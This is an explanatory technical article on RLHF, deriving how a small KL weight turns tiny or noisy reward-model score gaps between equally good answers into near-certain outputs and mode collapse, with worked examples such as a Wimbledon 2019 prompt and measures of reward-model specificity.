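# How a small KL weight turns tiny or noisy reward differences into near-certain outputs

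## What do the reward model and the KL weight ask a language model to do?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model that can already write fluent text. Developers first train a second network, the reward model, to give any answer a score that tracks human judgements of quality. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The KL weight β sets the strength of that penalty, and it is very low in many published recipes. A difference in score too small to mean anything can then make the model give the higher-scoring answer almost every time.

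*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" and lists six correct answers. Novak Djokovic and Simona Halep won the singles titles, and the other four players won in doubles. ArmoRM, a reward model tested in the paper, scores Djokovic at 0.084 and Halep at 0.074. If the original model gave all six names equally often and the KL weight β is 0.001, the model that best satisfies the training objective names Djokovic about 22,000 times for every time it names Halep.

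A user who asks once gets a correct answer and sees no problem, but over many tries the five other correct answers almost never appear. A user who mistakes the model's consistency for confidence will conclude that Djokovic is the better answer. The loss is larger in open-ended work. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that creative writing depends on varied output, and that training needs variety to find better solutions.

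### From comparisons to scores

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer y to a prompt x. Researchers call this distribution the policy and write it π(y | x). The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the policy made before reinforcement learning, usually after fine-tuning on example answers. Its answers are fluent and generally reasonable, and developers want to preserve those qualities during reinforcement learning.

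The reward model r(x, y) is often a language model too, altered so that it puts out one number. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a family of NVIDIA reasoning models, the developers took a 72-billion-parameter language model, added a linear layer on top, and trained the result on 82,000 pairs of answers in which one answer was marked as preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, supplies the link between such choices and scores. It gives the chance that a person prefers answer a to answer b as

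P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. A reward gap of zero means an even chance. A gap of 0.1 means 52.5%, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the data, as *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) sets out.

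This formula depends only on the gap between two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change any predicted choice, so comparisons determine the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. The formula also has no outcome for a tie, and it predicts an even split only when two scores are equal. Annotators do report ties, but the Nemotron-Cascade developers removed pairs rated as similar, which shrank one of their datasets from 40,000 comparisons to 36,000.

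### The objective and the distribution that maximises it

For a single prompt, which the notation can now leave out, training tries to maximise

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over answers y drawn from the policy. The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

summed over all answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. This kind of objective began in optimal control theory, and Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models in 2019, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

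The weight β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose the reference model spreads its probability evenly over the six Wimbledon champions. Moving all of it onto Djokovic raises the expected ArmoRM score from 0.052, the average of the six, to 0.084, a gain of 0.032. It also produces a divergence of log 6, or 1.79 nats. At β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.09, which is larger than the gain, so the move lowers the objective. At β = 0.001 the penalty is only 0.0018, and the gain is about 18 times the penalty.

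The best policy of all has an exact formula, which takes a few lines to derive. Writing both terms of J as one sum over answers and taking out a factor of −β gives

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · [log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β].

The last two terms in the bracket combine into −log(π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)). The quantity inside that logarithm is the reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the score. Over all answers these products do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Call their total Z and divide by it:

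π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Substituting log π*(y) + log Z for log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β turns the objective into

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second term is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique maximiser, and raising the objective is the same as reducing the KL divergence from the policy to π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the identity in this form, and Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* derives it starting from the divergence.

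We call π* the target distribution. It starts from the reference model's probabilities and shifts them towards high-scoring answers, slightly when β is large and sharply when β is small. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its score. A constant added to every score cancels between the numerator and Z, so it doesn't matter here that the Bradley-Terry model leaves that constant undetermined.

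GX-Chen and colleagues conclude from the formula that reinforcement learning can reduce the variety of a model's answers even when the optimiser works perfectly. If π* itself puts nearly all its probability on one answer, a perfect optimiser will arrive at exactly that distribution. Better data or more computation might then not cure the loss of variety, although developers often treat it as a defect of the optimiser.

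The target distribution gives the direction of training, but a given run may stop well short of it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each one according to how it compares with the rest of its group. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the usual way of estimating the KL term in GRPO gives a biased gradient, so the training steps do not follow the gradient of J exactly. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues computed the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence for a summarisation task and a safety task. Policies trained with GRPO, or with the older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization), scored well below that limit.

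### Quality, opinion and error

A near-tie is a set of two or more answers whose true quality is equal or almost equal, such as the six champions. Reward noise is the part of a score that does not reflect true quality. Viswanathan and colleagues write the score as

r(y) = s · u(y) + d + η(y),

where u is true quality in whole-number grades, s is the reward difference between neighbouring grades, d is a constant for the prompt and η is the noise. Between two answers of the same grade everything cancels except η. The target distribution contains that noise as a factor exp(η(y)/β), so a small β enlarges it just as it enlarges real differences.

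Sharpening means that a policy concentrates its probability on fewer answers. This is the goal of training when those answers are better. Mode collapse is the extreme case, in which one or a few answers have nearly all the probability.

Whether sharpening is justified depends on where the reward gap came from. Some gaps reflect quality. For example, the Wimbledon test also includes a wrong answer, Jack Sock, which ArmoRM scores 0.049 below Djokovic. Moving probability from Sock to Djokovic improves the policy, and few people would object that its answers become less varied.

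Other gaps reflect a split of opinion. Suppose that sixty people in a hundred prefer a short condolence note to a long one. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to their votes scores the short note higher by log(60/40), about 0.41. The model has learned the vote correctly, but a narrow majority is a weak reason never to write a long note. With β = 1 and a reference model that writes both equally often, the target distribution gives the short note 60% of the time, matching the vote. Any smaller β exaggerates the majority. Viswanathan and colleagues count this kind of gap as spurious when the answers are equally useful, because it comes from personal context, differing interpretations or bias. That seems right for a factual question with six correct answers, but it is more debatable for questions of taste, where what people like is part of what makes an answer good.

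Other reward gaps reflect error. Annotators misjudge, the data are limited, and the network picks up on features unrelated to quality. Labelling mistakes are probably most common when two responses are nearly tied. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) builds this into its simulated annotators, following psychological work on the limits of human judgement. The probability of a correct label is the sigmoid of the true reward gap, so when the gap is zero, both labels are equally likely.

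This is the same curve that the Bradley-Terry model uses for people's choices. A 52 to 48 vote could come from a public in which slightly more people prefer one answer, or from careless annotators judging two answers when one is slightly better, and we can't tell which from the comparisons alone. Asking the same people again would help, because their tastes should stay the same from day to day while their mistakes should vary. Most preference data contain no such repeats. Some datasets do collect several opinions on each pair, which at least shows where people disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) uses them to compare the gaps that reward models assign at different levels of agreement.

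### Which values of β developers use

Published KL weights mostly lie between 0.001 and 0.05. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports the best human ratings at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor ones at both 0 and 2. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) used 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) settled on 0.05, or 0.0325 with a large reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 0.001 in its first stage of reinforcement learning. It also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty restrained only the drift since the last replacement.

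KL weights in recipes from 2026 cover the same range. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which trains a safety classifier with another language model as judge, uses 0.001, and *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 0.002. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares 0.01 with 0.02 on learned reward models. Thinking Machines Lab's *RL Hyperparameters*, a tutorial for users of its training service, recommends starting at 0.05 and describes 0.1 and above as strong, though the software's default is zero.

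Setting the KL weight to zero has become common. The five training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) have no KL term, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in domains such as mathematics. Lambert gives GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 as further examples. He explains the trend partly by the source of the reward, because there is much less reward-model error to exploit when a program checks the answer. That doesn't explain every case, since Nemotron-Cascade used a KL weight of zero while training against a learned 72-billion-parameter reward model. Without the penalty, J is the expected score, so the best policy gives all its probability to the top-scoring answer, however small the margin. Only the limits of the training run then keep the model from reaching that policy.

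### Why β means nothing without the reward scale

These figures are hard to compare because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. The target distribution depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β, so multiplying every score by 10 at a fixed β has the same effect as dividing β by 10. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use this point in *Reward Bias Substitution* to explain how two reward models can rank every pair of answers the same way and still produce different policies.

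In the Wimbledon example, ArmoRM scores Djokovic 0.036 higher than Barbora Strýcová, one of the doubles champions. Skywork V1, a reward model with a much wider range of scores, scores him 0.4 higher. At β = 0.05 and with equal reference probabilities, Djokovic is about 2 times as likely as Strýcová in the target distribution under ArmoRM, and about 3,000 times as likely under Skywork.

Some developers standardise the scores to deal with this. The Llama 2 team did so partly to balance the reward against the KL penalty. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness* normalises scores throughout using the mean and standard deviation of the scores for the untrained policy's answers. Subtracting a mean does not change the target distribution, but dividing by a standard deviation does, because it in effect resets β, as *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026)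 notes.

The original form of GRPO divides score differences by the standard deviation of each group of answers, so it magnifies them most when the scores are nearly tied. Thinking Machines Lab leaves the division out on the grounds that it gives disproportionately large updates to questions whose answers score almost alike. The six champions' ArmoRM scores have a standard deviation of about 0.02. If they formed one group, the division would make every gap about fifty times larger, and a seemingly moderate β of 0.05 would restrain the policy only as much as 0.001 would on the original scores.

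## How much does a small reward gap change the odds?

Computing the target distribution exactly would take a sum over every possible answer, because of the total Z in its formula. Comparing two answers avoids that sum. Dividing the target probability of answer a by that of answer b cancels Z, and taking logarithms gives

log(π*(a) / π*(b)) = log(π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b)) / β.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a against b in the target distribution. It equals their log-odds in the reference model plus the reward gap divided by the KL weight, β. GX-Chen and colleagues base their analysis of mode collapse on this formula, which needs only the two rewards, the two reference probabilities and β.

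### Two answers

If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the first term on the right is zero and the odds are exp(gap/β). The table shows the effect of a 0.1 reward gap at different KL weights, counting only these two answers.

| KL weight β | Gap divided by β | Odds for the higher-scoring answer | Its share | Share of the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
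| 0.1 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% | 0.005% |
| 0.001 | 100 | e^100 to 1, about 2.7 × 10^43 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

By the same formula, the higher-scoring answer gets at least 99% of the pair's probability once the gap reaches β · log 99, or about 4.6β. That threshold is 0.23 at β = 0.05 and only 0.0046 at β = 0.001. With the smaller weight, scores would have to be accurate to the third decimal place to keep scoring errors from making one of two nearly tied answers almost certain.

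The exponential comes from penalising KL(π ‖ π_ref), the usual direction. Some methods penalise KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy is then β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the same pair of answers, this gives the higher-scoring one 95% at β = 0.01 and 99.5% at β = 0.001. The lower-scoring answer still becomes rare, but at β = 0.001 the odds against it are 200 to 1, compared with e^100 to 1 under the usual penalty.

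Most pairs of answers do not start level. A common phrasing can be far more likely under the reference model than an unusual one, and a reward gap in favour of the unusual one has to overcome that lead. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example from a small simulation. One good answer has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05. Another has a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of −5.95, so the reference model produces it about 6.7 times less often. The two are equally likely in the target distribution when the terms on the right of the formula cancel, which happens at

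β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132.

The target gives the familiar answer more probability above that value and the higher-scoring answer more below it. The familiar answer has 56% of the pair's probability at β = 0.15 and 35% at β = 0.10. The policies that GX-Chen and colleagues trained in the simulation also switched which answer was more likely between those two settings. Neither answer has more than 90% as long as β stays above about 0.06, but at β = 0.01 the higher-scoring answer is ten billion times as likely as the familiar one.

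### Exact ties

When two outputs have exactly equal rewards, the gap is zero, and dividing it by any β still gives zero. The target distribution therefore keeps the reference model's ratio between them, however small the KL weight. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this can also leave a model with little variety. If the reference model gives one correct answer a thousand times as often as another with the same reward, so does the target.

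Exact ties are normal when a program marks each answer as right or wrong. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that with rewards of 1 and 0, the target approaches the reference model restricted to the valid answers as β approaches zero. The paper's toy example has five answers with reference probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%, and only the first three are valid. In the limit, those three have probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%, in the same proportions as before.

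A small error in the reward can change this greatly when β is small. Suppose a learned reward model scores the first valid answer 1.01 and the other two 1.00. At β = 0.1, the first answer's share is 22%, just above the 20% it would have if all three tied. At β = 0.001, its share is 99.98%, although it was the least likely of the three under the reference model. A neural network's scores are finely graded, so two different answers will almost never tie exactly.

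### A narrow majority

The same arithmetic applies when the gap comes from a real difference of opinion, as with the condolence notes. If 51% of people prefer one answer, the corresponding reward gap is only log(51/49), or about 0.04. With equal reference probabilities, the target distribution gives the preferred answer 51% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same 51 to 49 split. It shows that the usual KL penalty reproduces people's preferences only if the KL weight is 1 and the reference model gives all valid answers equally often, which no real language model does.

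Xiao and colleagues are mainly concerned with lopsided reference models. At β = 1, the target odds of one answer over another are the reference odds multiplied by the odds that people prefer it. Suppose the reference model gives answer a 99 times as often as answer b, and 60% of people prefer b. The target still favors a by 66 to 1, giving it 98.5% of the time. They call the extreme form of this effect preference collapse, and stress that it persists even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

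To see how common such lopsidedness is, they sampled pairs of answers from two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, the reference model gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the preferences implied by the reward model were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is responsible, since a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words) and so shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. If so, the measurement probably overstates the danger to minority opinions, because a particular long text may be very improbable even when thousands of other texts express the same view.

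Lowering the KL weight β counteracts this kind of preference collapse by reducing the reference model's influence. In the example above, β = 0.081 would make the target match the 60% vote for b. If only 51% preferred b, the matching value would be 0.0086. No single β is right for both prompts, and a value low enough to correct a lopsided reference model on one prompt will exaggerate a narrow majority on another.

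### Many equally good answers

Open-ended prompts have many good answers, and the reward model scores each one with its own error. Suppose N answers are equally good and equally likely under the reference model. Each score is a common value plus an error η, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The errors are fixed, so the reward model gives an answer the same score every time.

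If N is large, the errors of answers drawn from the reference model follow the curve exp(−η²/(2σ²)). The target distribution multiplies this curve by exp(η/β). Adding the exponents and completing the square gives

−η²/(2σ²) + η/β = −(η − σ²/β)²/(2σ²) + σ²/(2β²).

The first term on the right describes another normal curve with the same width, centred on σ²/β instead of zero. Answers drawn from the target distribution therefore score σ²/β higher on average, even though all the answers are equally good.

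The constant left over, σ²/(2β²), is the logarithm of the factor that normalises the new curve. For any answer, the log-ratio of target to reference probability is η/β minus this constant. The average η in the target distribution is σ²/β, so the KL divergence is

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = σ²/β² − σ²/(2β²) = σ²/(2β²).

Halving β doubles the apparent gain and quadruples the divergence.

Two general results confirm these formulas. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves that the gain in expected reward can't exceed √(2σ² · KL) when the tails of the reward distribution are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. A reward that is pure normal noise reaches this limit exactly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gain always equals β times the sum of the two KL divergences between target and reference, one in each direction. In the normal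 case both divergences are σ²/(2β²), so the gain is again σ²/β. A plot of reward against KL divergence therefore looks the same for pure noise as for real quality differences with the same spread.

The divergence also gives the loss of variety. The exponential of a distribution's entropy measures its effective number of answers, which equals k for a distribution spread evenly over k answers. The reference model here has entropy log N, and the target has log N minus the KL divergence. The effective number in the target distribution is therefore about

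N · exp(−σ²/(2β²)).

The next table applies this to N = 1,000 and σ = 0.5. All its figures are approximations for large N.

| KL weight β | σ/β | KL divergence in nats | Apparent gain in reward | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 882 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 607 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 135 |
| below about 0.135 | above 3.7 | close to 6.9 | close to the largest error | one or a handful |

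### The freezing point

The last row differs because the pool runs out of answers with large enough errors. The target distribution favours answers whose errors lie about σ/β standard deviations above the mean. The number of answers that high is roughly N · exp(−(σ/β)²/2), apart from a slowly varying factor, and it falls to about one when σ/β reaches √(2 log N). With a smaller β, the target would favour even larger errors, but no answer has them, so the highest-scoring answers get nearly all the probability.

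Physicists know this transition from the random energy model, a simplified description of disordered magnetic materials that Derrida (1980) solved exactly in *The Random Energy Model*. The model has 2^n states, each with an energy drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance nJ²/2, where J sets the energy scale. At temperature T, a state with energy E has probability proportional to exp(−E/T). This is the target distribution for answers that start out equally likely, with the score in place of −E and β in place of T.

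Derrida also used a counting argument. He computed the average number of states near each energy and noted that where this average is far below one, almost every sample of the model has no states. The lowest remaining energy determines a critical temperature of J/(2√(log 2)), below which the system is frozen in its lowest states. With σ² = nJ²/2, N = 2^n and the KL weight β as the temperature, this becomes σ/β = √(2 log N). *Exponential mixing time for the Davies dynamics* (2026) gives the same threshold in terms of inverse temperature, as √(2 log 2) for energies of variance n. Physicists usually write β for inverse temperature, so their β is large when the KL weight is small. *Top Singular Value in Sum-Products of Random Matrices* (2026) describes the transition as one from a very large number of typical states to a small number of extreme ones.

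Once β falls below its value at freezing, β_f, the output narrows gradually towards a single answer. In the limit of large N, the average chance that two independent samples are the same answer is zero above β_f and 1 − β/β_f below it. In the example, β_f is 0.135, so the chance is about a half at β = 0.067 and 99% at β = 0.001.

With a thousand answers the transition is more gradual than this, and 0.135 is best taken as its middle. Derrida found that the model approaches its large-size limit quickly above the critical temperature and very slowly below it. The largest of a thousand normal errors averages about 3.2 standard deviations, whereas √(2 log N) gives 3.7.

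The freezing point falls slowly as the number of good answers grows, because it depends on the square root of that number's logarithm. With σ = 0.5, going from a thousand answers to a million lowers the freezing point from 0.135 to 0.095. With 10^100 answers it would still be 0.023, which is above many published KL weights.

That last figure relies on normally distributed errors more than 20 standard deviations from the mean, and real reward models may never make errors so large. If the errors are instead spread evenly between two limits, again with a standard deviation of 0.5, many answers sit close to the upper limit and share the probability. For N = 1,000 and β = 0.01, the effective number is about 16, whereas normal errors would already have concentrated the probability on a few answers at a much larger β. With bounded errors, the effective number falls in proportion to β, so a very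 large pool of answers does give protection.

Treating the errors as independent is another simplification. Derrida called independence the crucial assumption of his model and a crude approximation for real materials, in which similar states have similar energies. Reward models probably make nearly the same error on close paraphrases. If so, N should count distinct kinds of answer, and the target would concentrate on one theme or format while the wording still varied, so a user could see many different stories with the same plot.

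Freezing also limits how well sampling can predict the effect of a given β before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimate the gain and the KL divergence for any β by scoring answers sampled from the reference model. They find that about a thousand samples per prompt are usually enough, but that the estimate converges more slowly at small β, where a few high-scoring samples dominate it. Because the estimate only reweights the sampled answers, its KL divergence can never exceed the logarithm of their number, which is 9.2 nats for 10,000 samples. As β shrinks, the estimate can therefore freeze onto the best sampled answer long before the true target distribution freezes.

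### When the answers also differ in quality

Real prompts have better and worse answers as well as near-ties. Suppose that true quality among the reference model's answers also follows a normal distribution, with standard deviation τ, and that the errors are independent of it. The target multiplies each answer's probability by exp(quality/β) · exp(error/β). Because the two factors are separate, each distribution shifts as it would on its own. Average quality rises by τ²/β and average error by σ²/β, so the real share of the total gain is

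τ² / (τ² + σ²),

whatever the value of β.

Noise of this kind reduces variety without changing the gain in quality, at least until the distribution freezes. For example, with N = 1,000, τ = 1, β = 0.5 and perfect scores, average quality rises by 2.0 and about 135 effective answers remain. Adding errors with σ = 0.5 raises the average score by a further 0.5 and reduces the effective number of answers to 82, but average quality still rises by 2.0.

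Noisy scores compare less favourably if developers hold the KL divergence fixed instead of β. The model then uses part of the permitted divergence to select for scoring errors, so the real gain is about 11% smaller than with perfect scores. The loss is similar after freezing, when the top-scoring answer has an average quality of about 2.9, against 3.2 for the best answer among the thousand. Both are far above the reference model's average of zero.

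*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives the same share for an answer selected by its noisy score. If independent noise were the only problem, true reward would always rise with the learned reward. In the paper's experiments, true reward eventually fell, so either some errors violated these assumptions or there were other failures.

Errors may be correlated with quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and shows that, for normal distributions, optimising the learned score still improves true quality as long as quality varies more than error does. In the target distribution, average quality rises by (τ² + c)/β, where c is the covariance of quality and error. If the reward model tends to overrate poor answers, c is negative, but it can't be lower than −τσ, so average quality still rises whenever σ is smaller than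 τ. With τ = 1, σ = 2 and c = −1.5, the average score rises by 2/β while true quality falls by 0.5/β, so a smaller β makes the answers worse as well as more uniform.

Heavy-tailed errors, for which extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, are also dangerous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with such errors, even under a KL penalty, some policies reach arbitrarily high learned reward with no more true quality than the reference model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

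### Errors larger and smaller than β

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an exact formula for the true reward that developers lose by training on an imperfect reward model, which holds without any assumption about normal distributions. Write π* for the target under the true reward r* and N(y) for the error in the learned score of answer y. Their Proposition 3, rearranged, gives the loss as

−Cov(r*, exp(N/β)) / E[exp(N/β)],

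with the covariance and the average both taken over answers from π*. The loss depends on the error only through exp(N/β). Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the impact of an imperfect reward model grows exponentially as the KL weight falls, and they use this to explain why aggressive training against a learned reward often backfires.

Suppose two answers have true rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and equal reference probabilities, and the reward model overrates the worse answer by 0.2. At β = 1, this error multiplies the worse answer's odds by 1.2, and the expected true reward falls by 0.005. At β = 0.01, the same error multiplies the odds by nearly 500 million, so the policy gives the worse answer almost every time and the expected true reward falls by 0.1.

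The odds grow exponentially, but the loss can't exceed the difference between the best and worst true rewards. Loss also occurs only if the covariance is negative, meaning that the errors favour worse answers among those that π* would give. If all the answers are equally good, the covariance is zero. Training can then collapse onto a single answer with no loss of true reward, and a benchmark that scores one answer per prompt would show no damage.

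Errors do much less harm when they are small compared with β. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) prove in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that the loss in the objective J, computed with the true reward and including the KL penalty, is at most the reward model's mean squared error divided by β. The mean is taken over answers from a policy between the ideal one and the one that results from the learned scores. Because the error is squared, halving it cuts the bound to a quarter. For normal noise and equally good answers, the actual loss before freezing is σ²/(2β), half the bound.

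To use this, Zhao and colleagues first collect enough data to bring every error below β. The probabilities that the policies in question give each answer then differ by at most a fixed factor, so data from one policy is informative about the others. The data needed for this first stage grows as 1/β², so moving from β = 0.1 to β = 0.001 would multiply it by 10,000. The proof also assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward exactly, so that more data can remove any error. More data would not shrink a lasting bias, such as one toward long answers.

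When β is small, a small loss in J can accompany a large loss of variety, because J subtracts only β for each nat of divergence. Among N equally good answers, complete collapse onto one lowers J by β · log N. For a thousand answers and β = 0.001, that is 0.007, which is too small to detect in many training runs. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, the loss in J peaks at roughly 0.9 near the freezing point, then shrinks as β falls further, even as the collapse becomes complete.

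The noise affects all of these results only through its ratio to β. For the six Wimbledon champions, whose ArmoRM scores vary by about 0.02, that ratio is 0.4 at β = 0.05, and the approximate formula gives about 5.5 effective answers out of six. At β = 0.001 the ratio is 20, far above any plausible freezing point for six answers. To predict which of these outcomes a training run will produce, developers need to know β and how much their reward model's scores vary among equally good answers.

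## Why do equally good answers get different scores?

Skywork V1, the reward model with the wide range of scores, gives Novak Djokovic −1.3 on the Wimbledon prompt and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won a title in 2019. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scores higher than Farah, at −18.8. Viswanathan and colleagues treat all six champions as equally good answers, which is hard to dispute for doubles partners, who won the same final. Yet Skywork V1 gives Barbora Strýcová −1.7 and her partner Hsieh Su-wei −8.2. Farah's partner, Juan Sebastián Cabal, gets −15.4. If the reference model named Strýcová and Hsieh equally often, their 6.5-point gap would make Strýcová 665 times as likely as Hsieh in the target distribution, even at β = 1.

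ArmoRM makes similar mistakes. It scores Sock at 0.035, slightly above both Farah (0.032) and Cabal (0.031).

### Two measures

Most benchmarks check only whether the better of two answers scores higher, so they can't detect a gap between equal answers. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore use two measures, each with a tolerance ε below which a gap counts as a tie. Discriminative ability is the chance that the better of two unequal answers scores higher by more than ε:

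D(ε) = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε | u(a) > u(b)).

Specificity is the chance that two equally good answers score within ε of each other:

Spec(ε) = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε | u(a) = u(b)).

Oversensitivity is one minus specificity.

The Wimbledon test has six correct answers and two wrong ones, Sock and Martina Hingis (0.031 from ArmoRM). This gives 12 unequal pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and 16 equal pairs, 15 between correct answers and one between the wrong ones. With a tolerance of ε = 0.008, ArmoRM puts the correct answer clearly ahead in 7 of the 12 unequal pairs, so its discriminative ability is 58.3%. Only 3 of the 16 equal pairs fall within the tolerance, so its specificity is about 19%. With ε = 3, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83.3% and a specificity of 25%. Both of its failures on unequal pairs involve Farah.

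A larger tolerance ε raises specificity and lowers discriminative ability, so each figure is hard to interpret without the other. At ε = 0, any reward model with finely graded scores has a specificity close to zero.

Viswanathan and colleagues show that ordinary accuracy is a weighted sum of the two measures at ε = 0, with weights that depend on how many pairs are equal. On a benchmark without equal pairs, specificity has no weight. The best reward models agree with 94% of the annotated preferences on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of this kind, but that figure doesn't measure how they treat equal pairs.

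### A perfect ranking can still separate equal answers

Viswanathan and colleagues also prove that perfect discriminative ability is compatible with poor specificity. Their proof starts from their formula for the score, r(y) = s · u(y) + d + η(y), with grade u, grade spacing s and noise η. Suppose that every error is smaller than s/2 in size, and that answer a is at least one grade better than answer b. The reward gap is

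r(a) − r(b) = s · (u(a) − u(b)) + η(a) − η(b).

When a has a higher grade than b, the first term is at least s. The two errors differ by less than s, so a always scores higher. This reward model would therefore get a perfect result on any benchmark that only pairs answers with different grades. When a and b have the same grade, the first term disappears and the gap is η(a) − η(b), which is almost never exactly zero.

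If the errors are spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, the scores of two equally good answers differ by more than ε with probability (1 − ε)², where ε is in units of s. Specificity is therefore ε(2 − ε). Discriminative ability between neighbouring grades is 1 − ε²/2. A tolerance of ε = 0.1 gives 99.5% discriminative ability but only 19% specificity. The average of the two measures has a maximum of 5/6, at ε = 2/3.

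Under these assumptions, the average gap between the scores of two equally good answers is s/3. With s = 1 and β = 0.05, that gap gives odds of nearly 800 to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring one, even though the reward model never misranks two answers of unequal quality.

The argument assumes that quality comes in distinct grades. If quality were continuous, exact ties would almost never occur and specificity would have nothing to measure. Viswanathan and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that people can perceive only limited differences between answers. This is plainly right for factual questions. With essays, a reader may see no difference between consecutive drafts in a series of small improvements but still see one between the first and the tenth, so any division into grades is partly arbitrary. A small β magnifies these imperceptible differences whether or not they are real.

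### Results on many prompts with ties

For evidence beyond a single prompt, Viswanathan and colleagues used a benchmark that does include equally good answers, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). Its Ties section has 102 prompts, written with some help from AI models, that each have several correct answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven.

A reward model's Ties score combines two conditions. The accuracy condition, weighted 0.6, requires every correct answer to score above every wrong one. The margin condition, weighted 0.4, requires the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one to exceed the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers. Ties is one of six equally weighted parts of the benchmark, so the margin condition contributes only about a fifteenth of the overall score.

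Viswanathan and colleagues object that even the margin condition allows large score gaps between equally good answers. For example, a reward model can satisfy the condition while scoring correct answers up to a point apart, as long as every wrong answer scores more than a point below the lowest correct one. At β = 0.05, a one-point gap gives odds of nearly 500 million to 1.

They measured specificity and discriminative ability on the same prompts for four widely used reward models. They normalised the scores for each prompt to make the scales comparable, and used a tolerance of 0.10, roughly a tenth of the range between the highest and lowest scores. The table gives the results for the unmodified scores.

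| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Accuracy condition | Margin condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 99.0% | 52.0% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 88.2% | 46.1% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 83.3% | 44.1% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 68.6% | 20.6% |

Skywork V1 almost always ranks correct answers above wrong ones, but its scores for two equally good answers fall within a tenth of the score range of each other only 42% of the time. This specificity is a little over twice the 19% expected from scores drawn uniformly at random across the range.

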